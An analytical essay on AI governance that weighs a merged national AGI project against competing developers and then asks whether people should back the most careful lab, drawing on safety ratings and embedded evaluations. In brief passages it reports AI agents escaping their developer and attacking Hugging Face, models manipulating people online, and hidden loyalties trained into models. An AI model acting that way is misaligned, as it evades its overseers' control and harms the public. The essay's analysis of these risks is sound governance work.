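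Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Pooling chips might speed up the merged project, which could then use the extra months for safety work when its systems were passing human level and caution mattered most. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps faster than the United States could. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made. The merged project would also probably be more bureaucratic than several separate firms and try fewer ideas.

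A longer lead also helps only if somebody is willing to use it to pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that merged its developers to beat China might find a pause politically harder, even with more time for one. Treasury Secretary Bessent already rejects a pause because of China, and he is unlikely to find one easier to accept once the government has spent public money on a project meant to win.

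### Security against theft

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money for guarding the model weights, and probably help from the intelligence agencies. Companies seemed to need that help. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that none of them had reached the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state takes level four or five. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes all the American frontier developers as "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party.

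Thieves can also pick the weakest of several targets. Suppose a foreign agency has a 50% chance of stealing from a merged project. If it instead tried three separate developers, with an independent one-in-three chance against each, it would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. To reduce that risk to 50%, each developer would have to limit the agency's chance of success to about 21%.

Hadshar and Davidson counter that a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. The number of some kinds of weak point also increases with the number of staff and buildings, so a very large project could have more of them than the firms it replaced. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several projects, or require them to secure themselves, though they admit they are not experts on this. They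 conclude that a merger would probably do more to protect the weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive after a merger.

Since 2024, open-weight models have weakened the security case for a single project. If American companies merged, the Chinese developer Moonshot could still publish models about three months behind the best public ones. A criminal who couldn't steal the newest model could wait and download one nearly as good. Security would matter far more if the merged project kept much stronger models unreleased, because the gap between those and the open models could be much wider.

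### Power in one place

A merger would concentrate power in several ways. The merged project would hold resources now divided among several companies, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It would have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI than if firms were competing for customers. It would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited time can be more deeply involved in one project than in five.

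Hadshar and Davidson worry particularly about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Rival developers would be among the few able to detect this. After a merger, the experts best placed to look for it would all have the same employer.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single organisation with so much power would attract people who want power, and that the ruthless ones would tend to rise. It also predicts that one organisation would spend less on testing its systems for deception than a whole industry would. The essay concedes that having many powerful developers is also dangerous, because more people could get AI that helps with biological weapons or cyber attacks, and everyone might be stuck in a race that nobody wanted.

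Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to disarm its rivals or stop them from building anything similar. Forethought calls this speculative, and other governments might step in first. But the possibility makes the choice of board members much more important.

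A merged project could still be accountable. Its founders could publish its risk assessments, let many companies adapt and sell its models, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last. A company with competitors has to sell its products to survive, but a monopoly sells them because of a policy, which whoever controls the monopoly may be able to change.

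### The verdict and what would overturn it

Only two of the effects have a clear direction. A merger would probably reduce racing between Western firms and increase the concentration of power, though nobody knows by how much. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether it would make theft or the race with China better or worse. They call the overall effect "very unclear" and say readers should not be very confident that a merger would be good. Their best guess is that it would do harm, because concentrated power could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship, or leave most people with little say in the future.

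They also list ways they might be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be secure enough. Perhaps China lacks the chips to respond, so a merger would lengthen the American lead. Someone may design a single project whose limits hold. Politics may allow a good version of a single project, or only bad versions of several. Regulation may fail to restrain competing firms. A merger may also be inevitable, which would leave little to decide.

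The doubt about regulation looks stronger now than in 2024, because Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law. But the same government would have to set up and supervise a merged project. Hadshar and Davidson recognise this connection, since both arrangements need competent officials. Evidence that Washington regulates badly is therefore only weak evidence for a merger.

Their verdict also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Suppose a merger would cut that danger by a tenth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the danger from misaligned AI at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would remove one point of risk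 and add three. Someone who puts it at 50% should support the merger, because it would remove five points and add three.

### The case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single project in 2024, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, though he meant it mainly as a forecast. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American developers would "voluntarily" merge under government direction, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he founded an investment fund for AGI after OpenAI fired him, so he has a financial interest in people taking his forecasts seriously.

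He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to be the most powerful weapon ever made. Democracies put such weapons under elected governments, and he finds it strange to make an exception for a company's chief executive, who might be able to use the weapon to overthrow the government. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, while the boards that AI companies set up to restrain themselves, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also rejects the idea that companies should have superintelligence as a check on the government, since nobody gives companies nuclear weapons for that purpose.

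Aschenbrenner's other main reason is speed. He imagines a year in which AI systems do most AI research and the situation changes every week. Test results are ambiguous, a spy reports that China has stolen the weights, and somebody has to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Separate companies would have to agree on the delay, and a regulator writing standards would be far too slow. He is sure that a group of start-ups would decide worse than a government project, but not that the government project would decide well.

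*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that the old restraints would hold. Congress barely supervised the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. AGI could also automate intelligence work, policing and much of the armed forces. If the government no longer needed generals, their refusal to obey illegal orders would no longer protect the public. Aschenbrenner accepts part of this and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

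Even if he is right that the state will take charge, it does not have to merge the developers. He compares the arrangement he expects to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but those are separate companies that compete for contracts. Hadshar and Davidson make a similar reply to people who think a merger is inevitable. They also doubt that rising costs must leave only one developer. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two developers could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition would also lower prices, so the revenue might have to be much more than double.

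So far, his forecast of the danger has been more accurate than his forecast of the government's response. He expected a demonstration of AI's abilities to alarm Washington, perhaps an AI hacking important systems on its own. OpenAI's escaped agents provided something like that in July 2026, but the government has not merged any developers or taken one over. It could still do so by 2028, the end of his forecast period.

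### More projects, more chances of disaster

Another argument for merging projects would apply even if nobody raced. Each project that builds AGI runs some risk of building a misaligned one. If that risk is 5% for each project and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of three projects builds a misaligned AGI is about 14%. If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the world should build as few AGIs as possible and inspect each one carefully.

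The reply is that one success might also save everyone. A developer that learned to build safe AGI could publish the method, prove to governments that rival systems were dangerous, or use its own AI to defend against them. Suppose each project has a 40% chance of solving the problem. The two views then give opposite advice:

| Assumption | One project | Five independent projects |
|---|---|---|
| One failure ruins everything | 40% chance of a good outcome | 1% |
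| One success saves everyone | 40% chance of a good outcome | 92% |

Which row is closer to the truth depends mostly on whether attack is easier than defence. The first row is favoured by the facts that people are easy to kill, a threat against a few can coerce many others, and an engineered disease spreads faster than a vaccine. The second row is favoured by the fact that today's models cannot destroy the world, so a developer that showed how to make them safe would probably have time to persuade other developers. The balance could shift from the second row to the first as the systems became more dangerous.

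It is also doubtful that separate projects are independent. Developers hire from one another and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in the usual method would probably appear in all of their models. Five similar projects therefore offer fewer than five independent chances of disaster or rescue. A single project can also take many chances by training one powerful model after another. A licensing office could limit the number of dangerous training runs without merging any projects, but neither a merger nor a licence in the United States would reduce the number in China.

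### Limiting a single project

Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting a single project to pre-training and safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would train them further for particular uses (fine-tuning) and sell access. Customers could still choose between suppliers, and many outside experts would work with the models and might notice a hidden loyalty.

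OpenAI's response to its escaped agents shows a weakness in this plan. The company paused reinforcement learning, which normally comes after pre-training. Under the plan, competing private firms would still do much of that later training, so they would need safety rules as much as they do now. The project would meanwhile hold a model stronger than any it had shared.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a rule to stop any leading project from pulling too far ahead. The project would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If a project's effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, its rivals would be a year behind, and if AI researchers cut that time to a month, the gap would shrink to a month. The rule would spread power, but it would also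 put near-frontier weights in more places where someone could steal them.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side on merging and asks how a government project could avoid an accident. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, to which Congress would give legal power to approve or refuse the riskiest steps. The project's engineers would have to present evidence of safety before and after pre-training, before staff used a model internally, and before a model received any new permissions. The project could go ahead only if more than a simple majority of the board agreed.

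Any engineer who feared an imminent danger could have a training run halted at once, just as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line. Keeping it halted would need approval from increasingly senior people. Engineers who disagreed with a decision could object anonymously through a representative. A separate audit team would check whether the safety methods worked, and a dedicated risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

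A group of officials would also follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as theft of the weights. A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to slow down. The board would limit how much research the project could hand over to its models.

Hastings-Woodhouse identifies a real advantage of a single project, which is that it could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American firm would overtake it. She also admits that nobody yet knows how to prove that a model far more advanced than today's is safe, so her rules would probably cause long pauses. A president who wanted to win a race would be tempted to dismiss the board rather than accept them. The Supreme Court's recent view of presidential power might let him, and her study does not cover concentration of power.

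### Who owns, who votes and who gets access

Several proposals fall between a national project and today's competing companies. They differ most in who could say no to the United States.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. Allies in that programme are divided into three tiers by how much they pay, and their tier determines how much technology they receive and how early. He expects the US government to make the decisions and only consult the others, who could leave if they objected. The threat to leave would give them some influence at first, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines and Taiwan makes the chips, but much less once the United States had a finished model in domestic computing centres.

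Belfield ranks his partnership against a private and a national project on seven aims. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding races, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security and last for feasibility. If every aim counted equally, the private and national projects would tie. The rankings are his own judgements. He also notes that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

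In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project in which the United States would share voting power with other countries. He borrows from Intelsat, the organisation that Western countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The treaty would expire five years after AGI was built or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

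The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that followed the rules 10%. The rest would be for sale. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as whom the AI should obey or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

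This limit is stricter than it first appears. The founders hold 67% between them, barely over two-thirds, so if even one of them refused, the United States might have to find votes elsewhere. Nobody could reach two-thirds without the United States either. But companies may buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23% for sale and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or about 67.5%. It would then pass the two-thirds test alone, and only the rule that six of the nine founders must agree would restrain it.

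MacAskill's design includes safeguards besides voting. Half the computing centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders would have access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, which could be unlocked only if six of the nine agreed. This arrangement protects the weights better in storage than in use, because the model has to run on computers, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill tentatively prefers his project to the alternatives but worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. He disagrees with Hadshar and Davidson less than it might seem, because they fear a merger that leaves one government in charge, and much of his design is meant to prevent that.

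*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership that would exclude both the United States and China. It is meant for countries with good researchers and some computing power, but too little to compete alone. Members would pool chips and data, pre-train models together, and let their own companies build products on those models. They would share costs and licences, and appointed managers would make most decisions under the members' supervision. The paper does not propose a voting rule.

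This would add a project to the race, which is a danger according to the argument about repeated chances. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete for researchers by being more responsible. But it would start far behind. By their figures, the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries had the equivalent of 79,000. The members would also depend on American chips, so Washington could slow the project with export controls.

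Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host country would regulate the companies and could stop unsafe work, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. He calls this "basically the status quo" and is not strongly convinced of it. He wants foreign governments to have a peaceful way to share in AGI, which might make them a little less eager to race for it.

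He also argues that shares would spread ownership more widely than an American national project. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, because it would exclude 95.8% of the world's people.

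That comparison works better for money than for control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If 1% of all shares were special and the rest ordinary, the owners of the special shares would cast 91% of the votes. Foreign shareholders would also have no guarantee of access to the models. Owning shares in Anthropic would not have protected them from the export letter of June 2026.

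| Design | Who owns | Who votes | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | US, allies and companies share the cost | US decides; others are consulted and can leave | US first, then allies by tier |
| Intelsat for AGI (MacAskill) | US 52%, other founders 15%, rule-abiding countries 10%, buyers 23% | Countries by shareholding; two-thirds for major decisions | Members, and countries that follow the rules |
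| Multinational blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) | Member countries, without the US or China | No fixed rule; managers under members' supervision | Members and their companies |
| Open Global Investment (Bostrom) | Shareholders worldwide | Shareholders, some with many votes per share | Customers, within the host country's rules |

### Does the number of projects matter less than their quality?

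Hadshar and Davidson conclude that having one project or several matters much less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly. A single project could be an unchecked monopoly or an accountable public body, and several projects could have useless rules or excellent ones. They would therefore rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than campaign for or against a merger.

Part of this is true almost by definition. Any category broad enough to contain both a dictatorship and a model institution will vary a great deal. It does not follow that the choice of category is unimportant, as some invented scores for how well the future goes can show:

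| | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 80 | 10 |
| Several projects | 75 | 40 |

Here the good versions are almost equal, and, as Hadshar and Davidson say, the quality of the arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. The number still matters, though, because a bad monopoly is much worse than badly regulated competition. If each arrangement has an even chance of turning out well, one project scores 45 on average and several score 57.5. The single project does better only if that chance is above about 86% for both.

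Someone more afraid of losing control of AI might give badly regulated competition a score of 5, because one reckless firm could cause a catastrophe. One project would then be slightly better at any level of competence. Even under the original scores, a merger could be the better choice if one project were more likely to turn out well than several. If one project had an 80% chance of turning out well and several had a 50% chance, the single project would score 66. The dispute is therefore largely about which failure is worse and which arrangement the available officials are less likely to mismanage.

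A government can merge several projects later, but it may be unable to break up a single project that already controls the world's most powerful systems. That is a reason to wait while it is so uncertain whether one project or several would be better. Aschenbrenner would reply that securing the weights and building a working team takes a couple of years, and that a merger in the middle of a crisis would come too late to prevent the weights from being stolen.

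## Should people back the most careful developer?

As long as several AI projects compete, the people who work for them, invest in them, give to them or buy from them have some influence over which one gets ahead. Many of these people want to use that influence to help whichever developer takes the most care. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Developers differ in ways that affect how dangerous their AI will be.
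2. Outsiders can tell which developer is more careful.
3. The difference survives competition and commercial success.
4. Support changes who leads, and doesn't merely speed everyone up.
5. A careful developer in the lead would spend its lead on caution.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is only about 33%. The consequences also depend on which premise fails. If outsiders can't tell which developer is most careful, they may support the wrong one. If support just speeds up every developer, it does harm, because dangerous systems arrive sooner and nobody is better prepared for them.

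Not everyone needs all five premises. A hospital that has to buy an AI model needs only the first two to justify choosing the more careful seller. An engineer who could teach at a university instead, or an investor who could buy government bonds, needs all five because they could choose not to support any developer.

### How the developers compare

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, collected public documents, test results and news reports on nine companies up to 3 June. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. They graded against absolute standards,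 so even the top-ranked company could get a low grade. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the area grades.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
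| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+, but the institute calls it a C+ in one place in its text.

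Anthropic came first in five of the six areas, so weighting the areas differently would rarely change which company ranks first. But Anthropic and OpenAI got the same letter grade in risk assessment and in existential safety, the two areas most relevant to the danger of losing control of AI. Much of Anthropic's advantage comes from governance, which includes company structure and whistleblower protection. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" for existential risk at any of the top three companies. These grades therefore give someone who mainly fears loss of control little reason to favour either Anthropic or OpenAI over the other.

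The gap between the top three and the bottom three is much larger. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no published safety framework at DeepSeek or Mistral. Even someone who doubts the details could reasonably conclude that developers differ, though part of the gap reflects how much each company discloses. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and it could not grade how well they protect their model weights because they rarely make that public.

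Two of the ten indicators for information sharing measure a company's cooperation with the institute itself. One is whether the company answered the survey. The other is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could decline to sign for reasons unrelated to carelessness. The institute also keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed that Anthropic was better than OpenAI or were sharply divided.

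The results also reflect the values of the experts, who criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school, but credited its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A reader who thinks no developer should work for an army would give Anthropic a lower score, and one who thinks democracies need the best weapons might give it a higher one.

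The grades also predate some of the most important evidence, because the institute stopped collecting before OpenAI's agents escaped in July and OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra in September. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use, because they combine technical work with governance and transparency. A newer tracker measures behaviour more directly by rating how models act as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences, with open-weight models doing worst.

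A company's accident record is not clearly better evidence than either rating, because there have been few serious accidents and luck affects them. Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he notes that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and thinks this is partly luck. Anthropic's models had also manipulated people on the internet. He writes that the problem is "not about one particular company", because competition pushes all of them to spend too little on safety.

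### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outsiders could judge developers better if someone they trusted could inspect the companies from the inside. Since the launch of GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of some models before release. For GPT-5, they tested, among other things, whether it could deceive people or help plan laboratory work. But these groups mostly examined a model, and a company whose model passes its tests can still make reckless decisions about the next one. The Index's reviewers also noted that some of OpenAI's external testing ended only after staff were already using a model widely within the company.

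Embedded evaluators can examine the company as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to remove sensitive details. Anthropic says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess. It also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

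OpenAI announced its own programme in November in a post called *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The two companies' terms are similar, and neither lets evaluators publish everything they see.

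METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic helps show how much the public can learn from such access. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

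Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a good reason if racing is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. METR was at least able to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

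The access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In a report published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement gave a more reassuring impression than the private one, though it was not false.

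A report on one company cannot show which of two companies is more careful. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) allows a better comparison because it assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and approved the non-public information that METR released about it. If the companies repeated this every year on identical terms, backers would have far better evidence for comparing them.

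*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that chooses its own auditor may choose a lenient one, so backers will need to know who the auditors are and what they may publish.

### Promises that changed

A judgement of a developer that is correct today can be wrong in two years. A new employee's work may take that long to matter, and by then the company may have more customers, new investors and a closer rival. The best evidence on whether carefulness lasts is how well developers have kept promises that were easy to make at the time.

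Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of danger, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and the precautions required at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than its precautions. A version from October 2024 added that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the promise to pause even if competitors did not with a promise to consider delay, under conditions that include what competitors are doing. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

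OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would stop developing one whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. The Index's reviewers also want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's internal safety group.

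Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their safety pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues may explain why all four companies moved in the same direction. A promise to keep one's own safety above some level, whatever rivals do, works like a law that binds only one team. In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.5 for the leader alone let the rival win with a safety level of about 0.3. A company that cared only about preventing disaster might therefore drop such a promise. But this defence of dropping the promise also weakens the case for backing the company, because if competition forces careful developers to behave like the others, the difference between them shrinks when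 the race gets close.

OpenAI made an even more ambitious promise in its 2018 charter, which committed it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race without time for precautions. According to the charter, a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

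OpenAI has never acted on its charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. It can reply that no rival has met the condition, and nobody outside the company can prove otherwise, because OpenAI decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are. In December 2026 Anthropic is level with OpenAI in capability and ahead of it in the Index, which is roughly the situation the charter described, yet the two companies are competing harder than ever. Whatever the promise's formal status, a backer should give it almost no weight. Anthropic's supporters can't point to an equivalent promise, so a person who backs either company should expect it to keep competing if the other pulls ahead.

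Some differences between developers have outlasted their written promises. Anthropic gave up a military contract in early 2026 rather than drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI gave up a major product launch by withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions cost money, which makes them better evidence of character than a policy document. The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale acknowledges existential risks from the technology, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI* (2026). Investors who buy shares after reading that warning have not thereby agreed to lose money to reduce the danger.

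### What support does to the race

In the racing model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.8, support has these effects:

| Situation | Lead | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any support | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Support widens a careful leader's lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Support helps a careful follower close the gap | 0.1 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
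| The follower draws level | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The follower moves ahead | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

Helping a developer that already leads makes the race safer. Helping one that is behind makes the race more dangerous until that developer takes the lead. The danger then falls, but it returns to its original level only when the new leader is as far ahead as the old one was. Backers of a careful follower are therefore betting that the race will not end before then. Whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads depends on the month and the test, so many backers cannot know whether they are helping a leader or a follower.

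In the formula, a careful leader does no better than a careless one with the same lead. How careful a developer is matters more when it is second. Suppose the follower would never let its safety fall below 0.5, and the leader knows this. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7, just as it could under a legal minimum of 0.5 for both. The leader can also be safer if the follower minds less about losing. In this model, the world is better off with the careful developer in second place.

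That odd result assumes that any leader will use a spare lead to improve safety, which many supporters of careful developers would reject. If a reckless leader would use it to gain more speed or profit, it is better to have the careful developer in front. The case for backing a careful developer therefore requires both that it would use a lead to be more cautious and that its rivals would not.

The effect of support also depends on where it comes from. Suppose a team of researchers adds 0.01 to the capability of whichever developer employs it. If the team moves from a university to the leader, the lead grows by 0.01, which raises the leader's safety by 1.25 percentage points in the model. If it moves from the follower to the leader, the lead grows by 0.02 and safety rises twice as much. Both moves have the drawback of making the world's most capable AI more capable, by 0.01 in each case.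 The effect of either move is much smaller if the leader would otherwise have hired people nearly as good.

The same reasoning applies to money. Investors who buy new shares pay for chips and salaries, while those who buy existing shares mostly pay the previous owner. A customer's subscription helps the developer a little, and more if the customer would otherwise have paid its closest rival. A donor can avoid the problem by funding work that gives no developer an advantage, such as independent evaluation. METR takes no money from Anthropic for its assessments, so somebody else has to pay for them.

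There is little evidence that support can give a developer a lasting lead. Since GPT-4, no developer has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for much more than three months, although investors have put vast sums into several. Rivals hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, and one company's success encourages investors to fund others. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report shows that the company takes this problem seriously. But a developer cannot hide its products from rivals, and a good product shows them what is possible.

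### Would a careful leader slow down?

A developer with a lead has time, which it can use to test and fix its models or to get further ahead. Anthropic used some of its lead to be cautious when it withheld Mythos from the general public in April 2026, though it continued developing successors.

METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before counts against backing it as the most careful developer. A company could speed up to build a lead that would let it slow down later, when the danger was greater. But supporters have to trust that it intends to slow down, because a developer that only wanted to win would behave the same way until then.

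The developers' statements about pausing are not very reassuring. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed slowing down or pausing under some conditions. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call depended on several companies in several countries stopping at once, with checks on each other. None of the proposals defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A developer that will stop only when everyone else does has no use for a lead, since they would all stop together whoever was ahead.

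The lead may also be too short to help much. If the second developer needs three months to catch up, a careful leader can do at most three months of extra safety work before it loses its lead. If AI then doubles the speed of everyone's research, the same gap in capability closes in about six weeks. Safety researchers would also need to know how to use the time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

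A six-week lead is still useful because it gives a developer time to fix a leaking test environment or warn governments about a new danger. But that is probably too little time to solve a scientific problem on which Hubinger says his own company is "not clearly on track".

### Joining, staying and leaving

The choice of developer matters most for employees, because they give a developer most of their working lives and few others can do their jobs. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models, he made a frank case for joining. He put the chance at 10% or more that the kind of technology Anthropic builds would destroy humanity's future, and wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined anyway because he thought the work was important and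 that he could do more good there than outside.

His argument does not require all five premises. If a company will build a powerful model whether or not he joins, the model's character matters, and somebody thoughtful should work on it, even if the company is no more careful than its rivals. The weak point is the assumption that the company would build the same model without him. Hiring a respected philosopher may help the company recruit others, including people who make its models more capable.

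Jacob Coxon decided the other way. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pre-training, the work that does most to make models more capable. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts within two days. He did not join a rival, and BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he was leaving the industry.

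*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Coxon's complaint: the safety work at the two companies is inadequate for the pressure it is under. Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. Researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks that private companies should not make this decision alone. His complaint mainly challenges the third premise, and he had worked at both of the companies that someone backing the most careful developer would most likely consider.

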